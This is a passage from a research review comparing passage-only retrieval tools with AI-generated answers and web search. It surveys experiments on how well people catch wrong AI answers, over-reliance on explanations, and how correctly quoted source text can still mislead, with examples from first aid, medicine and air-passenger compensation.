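Compared with a list of links, a passage-only tool mainly saves the user from opening several pages. Now that search pages can have a generated summary at the top, such a tool also has the advantage of leaving out text that may be wrong. A new comparison could favour the passages more than the 2024 study did if it measured mistakes, or less if it measured only convenience.

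### The missing trial

No trial seems to have compared how passages alone, generated answers and web search affect the quality of people's decisions. *To Believe or Not To Believe* comes closest, but its participants were given an AI answer and checked it using the full document, retrieved passages or a model's explanation, and none of them searched the web.

A trial of the air passenger chatbot would need four groups working on the same problems: one with Google, one with a simple search box for the 88 pages, one with the chatbot, and one with answers that a model wrote from the chatbot's passages. Comparing Google with the search box would show how much the collection helps. Comparing the search box with the chatbot would show what the sub-queries and the display add, and comparing the last two groups would show whether writing an answer improves or worsens decisions. Lawyers could grade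 what each traveller decided to claim, from whom and by when. Some problems should have no answer in the collection, to test whether people notice.

Such a trial would have to be much larger than the 2024 study. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups at the 5% level, the approximate number of people needed in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

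Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of correct decisions in the two groups. To reliably detect a difference between 45% correct with one tool and 55% with another, a study would need about 390 people in each group, making one decision each. Together, the 15 participants in the air passenger study worked on 30 problems with each tool. Even if the researchers had graded the answers, they could have reliably detected only a very large difference, such as 33% correct with one tool and 67% with the other.

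## Experiments on checking AI answers with passages or explanations

Several experiments have compared ways of checking an AI system's answers. In the one most relevant to passages, people who checked answers against retrieved passages caught about twice as many wrong answers as people who read a language model's explanation, but they also rejected more of the right ones.

### The CSIRO experiment

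Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, randomly assigned 162 people in the United States to three groups of 54. Each person judged 15 answers that a language model had supposedly extracted from three news articles about threatened species. The answers covered the study's location, the digital technology it used, the threats to the animal, the main finding and the recommended actions.

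The model's own answers were all correct, so the researchers also had it write "plausible but incorrect" ones and mixed them in to make about 30% of the answers people saw wrong. One article was about the capercaillie, a large grouse. The correct answer was that feeding its predators had cut attacks on nests from 53% to 22%. The false answer gave a 35% rise in breeding success, which sounds just as likely to someone who hasn't read the article.

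One group checked the answers against the whole article, which they could search. The second group saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer in a keyword search. The third read a language model's explanation of the answer. The second and third groups couldn't open the article.

| | Whole article | Three passages | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgement (seconds) | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
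| Correct judgements | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted as correct | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Workload (0 to 20) | 11.6 | 9.7 | 9.5 |
| Trust in the AI that gave the answers (1 to 7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |

The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant, and all three groups were about equally confident in their judgements. Passages therefore saved more than a quarter of the time with little apparent loss of accuracy, and explanations saved almost half. However, the times cover only correct judgements, so they don't show how quickly people accepted a wrong answer.

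The acceptance rates differed much more. Since about 70% of the answers were correct, a perfect judge would have accepted about 70% of them. People with explanations accepted significantly more than 70%, and people with passages accepted significantly fewer.

### Missed errors and needless rejections

Overall accuracy combines the effects of over-reliance (accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong) and excessive rejection (rejecting it when it is right). Irons and colleagues don't give a percentage for either, but their averages are enough to estimate both.

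Let A be the share of correct judgements, P the share of answers accepted, c the share of wrong answers that people caught, and r the share of right answers that they rejected. With 30% of the answers wrong:

- A = 0.7(1 − r) + 0.3c
- P = 0.7(1 − r) + 0.3(1 − c)

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives c = 0.5 + (A − P)/0.6, and adding them gives r = 1 − (A + P − 0.3)/1.4. For the group with passages, c is 0.5 + (0.831 − 0.647)/0.6, or about 81%.

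| Calculated from the averages | Whole article | Three passages | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 74% | 81% | 40% |
| Right answers rejected | 9% | 16% | 2% |
| Wrong answers accepted, per 100 answers | 8 | 6 | 18 |
| Right answers rejected, per 100 answers | 6 | 11 | 1 |

These figures are calculated, because the paper charts each group's accuracy on wrong answers without printing the percentages. They would change by about three percentage points if the share of wrong answers was really 27% or 33%. The statistics reported with the chart fit the calculation. The explanation group did significantly worse than both the passage group (by 1.78 standard deviations) and the whole-article group (by 1.18).

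Whether passages or explanations help more depends partly on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose only 10 answers in 100 were wrong, and people caught wrong answers and rejected right ones at the same rates. People with passages would accept about 2 wrong answers and reject 14 right ones, while people with explanations would accept 6 wrong answers and reject 2 right ones. Explanations would lead to half as many mistakes in total but three times as many accepted wrong answers. A nurse who doubts a correct dose and looks it up again loses a few minutes, which is usually better than giving a wrong dose. Rejecting a right answer can also do harm, for example if a traveller dismisses a correct statement about compensation and never claims it.

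### Why explanations led to over-reliance

Irons and colleagues explain the result with older research on automation. When a machine only gathers information, people stay engaged because they still have to make the decision. When it also recommends a decision, they tend to become complacent and learn less about the situation, which makes errors harder to notice. Participants had to reach their own judgement from the passages, but the explanations already included a verdict.

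The trust ratings are consistent with this. People who read explanations trusted them no more than other groups trusted the passages or the article. But they trusted the AI that had produced the answers more than the other groups did, and across all groups, people who trusted it more accepted more answers. The researchers point out that the influence could run both ways, since someone who has accepted nearly every answer may conclude that the AI is reliable.

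Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) give a similar account in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, a review of research on errors by organizations' chatbots. They argue that sources make an answer easier to check, while an explanation can make it feel complete without making it easier to evaluate.

The experiment's design probably made the explanations look worse than they need to be. The researchers instructed the model to "justify why this answer is appropriate", even when the answer was wrong. But participants read that a different AI would check the answer and explain why it thought the answer was correct or not, so they had reason to expect an independent check and often got a one-sided defence. The model sometimes argued against a wrong answer anyway, and the researchers kept those explanations. A model asked to look for errors would probably have exposed more of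 them, so the 40% is weak evidence about automated checking in general.

The passages worked less well when an answer required synthesis. The researchers compared short, single answers, such as a study's location, with lists and summaries, such as the threats to an animal. Accuracy on the short answers did not differ significantly between the groups. All groups found the lists and summaries harder. People with the whole article judged these significantly more accurately than people with explanations. They were also somewhat more accurate than people with passages, but that difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

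Of these harder answers, people shown explanations accepted the most and people shown passages accepted the fewest. Irons and colleagues suggest that people may reject an answer when three paragraphs are not enough to confirm all of it. They examined this pattern only after the main analysis and call the findings preliminary. If the pattern holds, it matters for legal and medical questions that take several passages to answer.

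### An earlier test with ChatGPT

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) found a similar pattern with GPT-3.5. The study used 200 claims, half of them true, that people had written to be hard to verify. Eighty crowd workers judged 20 claims each. One group had no help, another saw ten paragraphs retrieved from Wikipedia, and a third saw ChatGPT's verdict with an explanation based on the same paragraphs.

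People without help were right 59% of the time. Passages raised this to 73% and explanations to 74%, but people with explanations needed only 1.01 minutes per claim, compared with 2.53 minutes for those with passages. As in the CSIRO experiment, the overall figures conceal what happened when the model was wrong, which it was on 22% of the claims:

| Accuracy of people's judgements | ChatGPT's verdict was right | ChatGPT's verdict was wrong |
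|---|---|---|
| No help | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |

When the explanation was wrong, people would have done better with no help. They said that the explanations looked convincing, especially those that quoted the passages, and that they didn't know enough about the subject to disagree. People who caught a wrong explanation most often noticed that it contradicted itself.

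The passages helped only modestly on the same claims. People who had them were 54% accurate, which is barely better than guessing, and the difference from the 49% without help could be chance with 16 people in each group. Claims that misled ChatGPT may have been difficult for everyone. Some of the difficulty came from the search, which found all the necessary evidence for 81.5% of the claims. When some evidence was missing, ChatGPT's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 67.6%, and people with passages also did worse.

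People shown both the passages and the explanation took slightly longer than people shown only the passages and were not significantly more accurate. They sometimes rejected a correct explanation because they had misread the evidence. One participant found only a couple of Bee Gees tours in the passages but still judged it true that the band had toured eleven times.

The last row of the table comes from a design meant to keep people from relying too much on ChatGPT. ChatGPT wrote one argument that the claim was true and another that it was false, and people chose between them. They caught more of ChatGPT's errors but lost much of the benefit of its help when its ordinary verdict was right, because it could also argue well for a falsehood. For a false claim that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in career wins, ChatGPT repeated "third" in the supporting argument and gave the correct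 rank, fifth, in the opposing one, but included nothing in either to show which number was right.

### Whether people read the evidence

Passages can only help people who read them, and users of ordinary products often don't. Irons and colleagues left out articles for which a participant had not opened enough of the supporting information, so their results cover only cases where people did look at it.

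*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 308 people answered difficult factual questions after seeing an AI system's answer. Sometimes the answer came with an explanation, links to three sources, or both. When links were present, people opened at least one in only 22% to 28% of the tasks.

The links still reduced agreement with wrong answers. With neither links nor an explanation, people gave the same wrong answer as the AI 78.2% of the time. An explanation alone raised this to 82.8%, links alone lowered it to 68.2%, and the two together left it at 76.9%. Links alone also raised agreement with correct answers, from 67.2% to 73.4%. Over-reliance remained high partly because Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot had answered correctly, so the AI's wrong answer often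 matched what people would have guessed anyway.

Links may also reassure people who never open them. Several of Kim and colleagues' participants wrote that an answer seemed more credible because it came with sources. In *Can Users Detect Biases or Factual Errors in Generated Responses* (Łajewska, Balog and colleagues, 2024), 96 crowd workers rated answers to which the researchers had added errors. The workers did not reliably recognize the errors, and a missing or invalid source did not make them less confident in an answer. One answer recommended Penedès in Spain for its Malbec wine and linked to a real page about wine tours there, but the region doesn't produce Malbec.

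People seem much more likely to check the evidence when it is beside the answer. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, gave 208 people an AI system's verdicts on eight claims from fact-checking websites. For each claim, participants could open two documents in the same window with one click. Almost two thirds opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any.

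In Warren and colleagues' experiment, participants chose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research. They used correct verdicts 73.4% of the time and incorrect ones 35.7% of the time, and seeing a written explanation made no significant difference. This is the best evidence that explanations don't always cause over-reliance. People who saw an explanation in the CSIRO experiment had nothing else to check, while Warren and colleagues' participants could compare it with the documents, and some reported spotting errors in the AI's logic that way.

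The explanations did reduce reading. Among people without one, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that had explanations. People given an explanation can check less even when the evidence is easy to reach, which would matter more if the decisive text were in a document they skipped.

Warren and colleagues withheld the sources' names, and participants tried to guess how reliable each document was. Some trusted text more when it contained statistics. A passage-only tool that names and links its sources avoids some of this guesswork, but statistics can still make a passage seem more authoritative than it is.

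### Better detection, lower ratings

People who can check an AI system's answers may come to like the system less. In *Catch Me if You Search* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 560 people in the United States rated nine answers from language models. A third of the answers were true, a third contained a minor falsehood and a third a major one. Some people saw only the answers, some also saw the top three Google results for the question, and some had to run a search themselves. The average ratings, from 1 to 5, were:

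| | No search results | Results supplied | Own search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of true answers | 3.98 | 3.99 | 4.16 |
| Accuracy of answers with a minor falsehood | 3.66 | 3.37 | 3.42 |
| Accuracy of answers with a major falsehood | 3.01 | 2.65 | 2.63 |
| Overall opinion of the system | 3.55 | 3.34 | 3.33 |

Search results made people more doubtful of false answers without making them doubt true ones. This differs from the excessive rejection in the CSIRO experiment, perhaps because about nine in ten sets of results included a correct answer. But even with search results, people rated answers with a minor falsehood above the middle of the scale. A minor falsehood, such as a slightly wrong deadline, can do as much harm as an absurd one.

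Only people who searched for themselves became more convinced that true answers were true. Nahar and colleagues compared the two sets of results and found no difference in relevance or correctness that would explain this. They suggest that people are suspicious when a system presents evidence for its own answer.

The lower opinion of the system could lead a company that judges its product by user ratings to conclude that showing evidence makes the product worse, even though the evidence helped people notice errors. The researchers add that people who wanted an answer for themselves might appreciate being able to check it, unlike participants paid to rate a set of questions.

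*PaperTrail* (2026) describes a tool that matches the claims in answers about research papers with the supporting evidence. People trusted the language model less when they used the tool, but how much they relied on the model's output did not differ significantly. Some participants had little time to edit the answers, which may have hidden an effect on reliance.

Telling people directly that an answer has no support seems to work better than leaving them to find out. In *Trust Me on This* (Łajewska and Balog, 2026), crowd workers compared two answers to the same question, one deliberately weaker, and chose which they trusted more. They then saw the same pair with added information about its quality, either a list of supporting passages, links from individual statements to passages, or a note on whether the answer covered the topic broadly. For weaker answers without sources, the note read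 in part "The response has no traceable origin".

Workers preferred the better answer in 84 of 300 comparisons before they saw this information and in 165 afterwards. In 69 cases they switched from the weaker answer to the better one. Links from individual statements produced 27 of these switches, lists of passages 23 and notes on coverage 19. Each type came with different questions, so this ranking is uncertain. Only 21 workers took part, and six of them made 180 of the 300 comparisons.

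All of the added information was true, which a real system could not guarantee. Even so, workers did not favour the better answer in 45% of the comparisons. Their comments show that they also valued clear wording, practical advice and specific examples, and that some ignored sources when they considered a question subjective.

### When there is no AI answer to check

Nearly all of these participants were checking an AI answer, which a passage-only tool never gives. Users of such a tool can't over-rely on a generated answer, but they have to form their own, and if they misread a passage, they have no conflicting answer to alert them. The 81% calculated for the CSIRO passage group therefore doesn't predict how often these users would reach the right conclusion.

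Finding the right passages is also harder without an AI answer. Irons and colleagues' software included the AI's answer in its search query, which helped it find paragraphs that confirmed or contradicted the answer. A tool that shows only passages has to search with the user's question alone. The experiments also supplied the questions or claims, whereas people in Bean and colleagues' medical trial often left out symptoms when they had to describe a problem themselves.

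Participants in most of these studies also knew their task was to judge accuracy. As Blanchard and colleagues point out, people using an organization's chatbot normally have another goal, such as finding a product or getting health advice, and may never think to check its answers. The same problem can arise with passages, since someone in a hurry may act on the first one that looks relevant.

The closest match to a passage-only tool is the group in Si and colleagues' study that saw Wikipedia paragraphs but no ChatGPT verdict. These people still had a specific claim to test, and they were wrong about 27% of the time. Warren and colleagues' first trial sessions are a more encouraging sign. Three people judged whether claims were true, with no time limit, and they often concentrated on the documents and ignored the AI's verdicts and explanations. The researchers then changed the task and added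 a five-minute limit to draw attention back to the AI.

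## When accurate source text still misleads

A tool can copy a passage perfectly and still leave the reader with a false belief. The passage may be missing a heading or sentence that its meaning depends on, or it may be complete but apply to a different question, country or year.

### A list of warnings that became advice

Featured snippets are boxes above Google's search results that quote a web page in answer to a question. In 2021, the snippet for the search "had a seizure now what" presented a source's list of things not to do as things to do. Without the heading "Do not", an item such as "hold the person down" becomes dangerous advice.

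Robertson's 2022 article in The Verge, *Google search will stop telling you when Snoopy assassinated Abe Lincoln*, reported that Google had just begun comparing snippets with other high-quality results to catch mistakes. Pandu Nayak, a vice president of search, acknowledged that this check would not have caught the seizure error. Preventing that error depended on getting the software to "extract enough of the context".

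In *Dr. Google's Advice on First Aid*, Birkun and Gautam (2023) searched Google for help with bleeding, chest pain, choking, seizures and a person who is not breathing, then compared 27 extracts from the results with international first-aid guidelines. Only three extracts included an instruction to call the emergency services, although 22 of the 27 source pages gave an emergency number. Eighteen extracts contained advice that was potentially harmful or unsuitable for an untrained person, such as applying a tourniquet.

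Birkun and Gautam suggest that the software picks the passage that most resembles the question, and that this passage may not contain the most important instructions. Showing the whole page would have helped, but some pages also omitted life-saving steps or included harmful ones.

### How the wording of a question changes the reply

*Retrieval-augmented systems can be dangerous medical communicators* (Wong, Ali and colleagues, 2025) looked for accurate but misleading replies from tools that write answers. The researchers sent 178 health queries to Google's AI Overviews and to Perplexity, a search engine that writes answers with citations. GPT-4o graded the replies, and the researchers spot-checked its grades.

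The researchers searched for 13 diagnoses that the medical literature largely treats as controversial, such as chronic Lyme disease and wind turbine syndrome. They searched for each diagnosis by name and then for its symptoms, a query that assumes the condition exists. They also searched for why each of 28 medical procedures was safe, why it was dangerous and what its complications were.

| | Google AI Overviews | Perplexity |
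|---|---|---|
| Replies that mentioned the dispute, when the query was the diagnosis's name | 100% | 100% |
| Replies that mentioned the dispute, when the query asked for symptoms | 56% | 69% |
| Overlap between the sources for "safe" and "dangerous" (0 to 1) | 0.16 | 0.31 |
| Replies about complications that included any statistics on how often they occur | 4% | 5% |
| Replies about complications that mentioned the procedure's benefits | 6% | 10% |

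The overlap is the Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of pages cited in both answers by the number cited in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If each answer cited ten pages, a score of 0.16 would mean the two answers shared about three pages, and 0.31 about five.

Even when two answers cited the same page, they used different parts of it. For example, two answers about kidney transplants cited the same British page, but the one about danger mentioned blood clots and nerve damage, while the one about safety mentioned the very low risk of getting cancer from the donated kidney.

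Wong and colleagues designed their queries to expose this behaviour and did not test what readers concluded from the replies. Google has also replaced the model behind its summaries since then, so the percentages may have changed.

Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, found no such slant in answers about pregnancy and baby care. They wrote neutral, positive and negative versions of yes-or-no questions, such as "Can infants have juice?", "Is juice safe for infants?" and "Is juice unsafe for infants?" In 118 sets where Google wrote an answer to all three versions, they found no evidence that the answers' emphasis on benefits or harms followed the wording.

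Both findings can be right. "Why is it dangerous?" assumes that the thing is dangerous, whereas "Is it unsafe?" leaves the answer open. Hu and colleagues also judged the tone of the answers, while Wong and colleagues compared the answers' sources.

### Which failures passages would prevent

The tools in Wong and colleagues' study generated their answers, so the percentages don't apply to a tool that only shows passages. But several of the failures can begin in the search, which both kinds of tool need.

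When someone searches for why an operation is dangerous, the search favours text about danger, whether the software displays that text or a model summarizes it. Google's featured snippets had the same weakness. In 2022, Google said that a search for "when did snoopy assassinate Abraham Lincoln" had produced a snippet with the correct date of Lincoln's assassination. The company said it had cut the number of snippets for questions with false premises by 40%.

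Shah and Bender (2022) give a more offensive example in *Situating Search*. Google answered the question "What is the ugliest language in India?" with a snippet naming Kannada, which about 40 million people speak. They argue that answering such a question without challenging it implicitly endorses its premise.

A passage-only tool could also omit the dispute over a diagnosis. If it splits pages at their headings, as the air passenger chatbot does, a search for symptoms will probably return the "Symptoms" section, but the page may mention the dispute only in its introduction. A model that receives both sections can combine them.

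Other failures depend on how much text the tool shows. When asked about a double mastectomy, one system wrote that many patients choose it for personal reasons, such as wanting to avoid the cancer returning. According to its source, the operation prevents no more cancer than less invasive surgery, except in high-risk patients with certain genetic mutations. A single quoted line would leave out one of these statements, while a longer passage might include both.

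Showing source passages prevents distortion through rewording. One generated answer described a "significant increase" in a diabetes statistic. The source had reported a small rise, from 10.3% to 11.6%, that was *statistically* significant, meaning that chance alone would be unlikely to produce it. A reader of the original could have seen both figures. Another answer, to a question about whether antibiotics cause colon cancer, began with "yes", although the studies had found only an association. A passage would not add that "yes", but readers often still infer a cause from an association.

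Hu and colleagues' audit found that copied text included advice to consult a health professional no more often than generated text did. The advice was missing from 92.8% of featured snippets, which are copied, and 89.4% of AI Overviews, which are generated. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreed standard for which questions need such advice.

### How often quotations mislead

Quotations rarely misrepresent the text around them. Worledge and colleagues sampled 1,383 citations from quoted answers and found three that failed to support the answer, all because GPT-4 had taken the quotation out of context. In entailed answers, which reword and condense the quotations, 23 of 998 citations failed, most often because the answer was more specific than its source.

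One of the three failures came from a question about the right to property under India's constitution. GPT-4 quoted the statement "Right to property is legal right but not a Fundamental Right" from a study website, where it was one of two statements in a multiple-choice question that asked which were correct. The statement is true, but the website could have printed a false one in the same place.

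The low failure rate covers only one kind of error. A citation passed if it supported at least one claim in the sentence, so the check did not measure what the quotation left out. The citations also pointed to extracts of about 1,000 characters, so the people checking them could have missed a caveat elsewhere on the page.

Joining separate sentences is riskier. In *Extractive is not Faithful*, Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022) had people examine 1,600 summaries that software had made entirely from text copied from news articles. Of these summaries, 30.3% contained at least one of five kinds of misleading text.

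One article reported that most people who try to climb Mount Everest don't reach the top, but leave their trash on the mountain. The next paragraph began "That's why" and described an Indian army team's plan to collect the trash. One summary of the article left out the sentences about trash, so the team seemed to be going because most climbers fail. Another joined two fragments and so suggested that 200 climbers had died cleaning up the mountain, when they had died trying to climb it.

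Most of the problems were less serious. In 15.4% of the summaries, it was unclear what a word such as "he" or "that" referred to, and 10.7% lacked the context that a word such as "but" requires. At most 5% had a faulty reference or connection that implied something the article did not support.

The summaries with the fewest problems were the first three sentences of each article. A tool that shows a whole section also keeps sentences together. Selecting separate lines, as Ive and colleagues' clinical system does, carries more of the risk that Zhang and colleagues describe.

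Highlighting can also separate a statement from its conditions. On 322 result pages that had both a featured snippet and an AI Overview, Hu and colleagues judged the two inconsistent 32% of the time. The figure rose to 41% when they compared only the highlighted words, so someone who reads only the highlights will see more contradictions. They did not determine which text was correct.

### The right rule for another flight

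Suppose an airline cancels a flight from Vancouver to Toronto, and the traveller asks a passage-only tool how much compensation to claim, without mentioning the route or country. The knowledge base includes guides to both Canadian and European rules, and their passages on cancellation use similar language, so there is little basis for ranking the Canadian one higher.

In this invented example, the top passage correctly states the European rule, which sets compensation at €400, and its link works. The traveller claims €400, and the airline rightly refuses. If the traveller then gives up, or argues until the deadline for a Canadian claim has passed, the accurate passage has cost them money the airline owed under Canadian rules.

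An outdated rule is harder to spot. Suppose Canada raises a payment from $400 to $500 for flights from 1 January, but the knowledge base still contains the old page. A traveller whose February flight is cancelled sees a rule for the right country, in the right currency, and claims $100 too little. If the new page replaced the old one, someone claiming for a flight from the previous December could claim $100 too much, because the old rule still applies to that flight.

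A generated answer could repeat either mistake, but it could also include a warning that the €400 applies only to flights covered by European rules, if the model detected that condition. A traveller who sees only the passages has to notice the condition without help.

Birkun and Gautam set Google's search region to the United Kingdom, but all three extracts with an instruction to call the emergency services gave the American number, 9-1-1. Shah and Bender describe a similar risk for someone in the United States who searches for a 24-hour advice nurse. The right number depends on the person's hospital or insurer, but web pages often say that "you" can call at any time. A list of results at least shows which organization each number belongs to.

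### Understanding and applying the text

Even the right passage can be hard to apply. A compensation rule may cover only cancellations "within the airline's control", and a traveller may not know whether a missing crew member counts. The definition could be in another passage, and only the airline may know why it cancelled the flight.

Small uncertainties add up when a rule has several conditions. If a reader judged each of four conditions correctly 90% of the time, and the errors were independent, they would get all four right only about 66% of the time (0.9⁴).

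The experiments by Google and by Si and colleagues suggest that people sometimes misunderstand source text, but no experiment seems to have tested how well people without legal training apply a copied legal passage to their own case.

Many people also interpret what they find without expert help. Hu and colleagues cite a 2024 survey of pregnant women in which more than 80% said online information had a medium to very high influence on their pregnancy decisions. Only 42% reported checking the information with their doctors.

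### Remedies and their costs

Longer passages would have included the "do not" missing from the seizure list and, for most of the first-aid extracts, an emergency number, but they take longer to read. The air passenger chatbot can show up to fifteen passages. At 1,000 characters each, these would total about 2,500 words, or ten minutes' reading. In the CSIRO experiment, the extra reading did not make people significantly more accurate.

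A simpler option is to show every passage with the page's headings and the sentence before it. The tool could put the rest of the page behind a link, but Kim and colleagues found that people often don't open links.

Labelling each passage with the country and dates its rule applies to would help the travellers in both examples. The date someone copied the page is less useful, because an old rule may still govern an old flight. Someone with legal knowledge has to assign the labels and keep them current, since an "in force" label becomes false when the law changes. This is feasible for a collection of 88 pages but much harder for a large one.

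Naming the source is easier but doesn't always reveal its viewpoint. One answer in Wong and colleagues' study cited the American College of Pediatricians without explaining that the text was a press release from a socially conservative advocacy group. Many readers would probably assume from the name that the group is a neutral professional body.

Asking travellers for their route before searching would be more reliable than labels, because the tool could then remove the European passage so that travellers don't have to reject it themselves. But developers would need to know which facts change the answer, and every question makes the tool slower to use. A fixed menu of departure and arrival countries requires no generated text. A language model could generate questions about a wider range of problems, but they might contain false assumptions.

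Plain-language summaries make difficult wording easier to understand, but a model can introduce errors when writing them. The label "AI-generated summary" identifies the text to check but doesn't make it more accurate. Summaries may also lead readers to check less, as Warren and colleagues found with explanations placed beside documents.

Experts could write the summaries in advance instead. In a related proposal for first aid, Birkun and Gautam call for search engines to stop extracting advice automatically and work with trusted research organizations. Writing the summaries takes experts time, and they have to revise each one when its source changes. A summary written in advance also can't account for one person's circumstances.

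### The case for better generated answers

Wong and colleagues agree that a classic search engine is better than the tools they tested, but they don't recommend returning to one. They take patients' existing use of generative AI as a sign that ordinary search left a need unmet. Many patients lack the time or medical knowledge to combine several dense sources.

They propose tools that still write answers but first take into account why the person is asking, what the source's author meant, and how the reader is likely to understand and act on the reply. Someone who asks for the symptoms of a disputed disease probably believes it exists, so the reply should mention the dispute. Someone who asks about complications should also learn how rare they are.

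One possible basis is the Rational Speech Acts framework, a mathematical model of how listeners infer what speakers mean. Applied to searches, it uses Bayes' rule to estimate a person's goal from their query:

P(goal | query) ∝ P(query | goal) × P(goal)

Suppose half of the people who look up an operation are deciding whether to have it and half are studying it. If 30% of the first group and 10% of the second ask why it is dangerous, then 75% of the people who ask are deciding (0.15 / 0.20). A balanced account of risks and benefits would suit them, but the 25% who are studying the operation might not want it.

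Wong and colleagues consider the objection that a patient who searches for complications may already know the benefits, and that a tool that adds them could seem patronizing and make its choice of sources harder to understand. They reply that people often search in ways that confirm what they already believe, and that research has found showing them contrary material reduces this bias. They would have researchers and clinicians use separate tools.

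The proposal is a research agenda, and Wong and colleagues did not build or test such a tool. The tool would also give the model more influence over the reply, and a reader might not notice when the model had guessed their purpose wrong.

A passage-only tool could use part of the idea without writing an answer. If a reader asked why a mastectomy is dangerous, the language model could add the sub-queries "How common are complications?" and "What are the benefits?" The reader would see which questions the model had added and could skip the passages below them. If the tool were limited to three sub-queries, as the air passenger chatbot is, these two would leave only one for what the reader asked.
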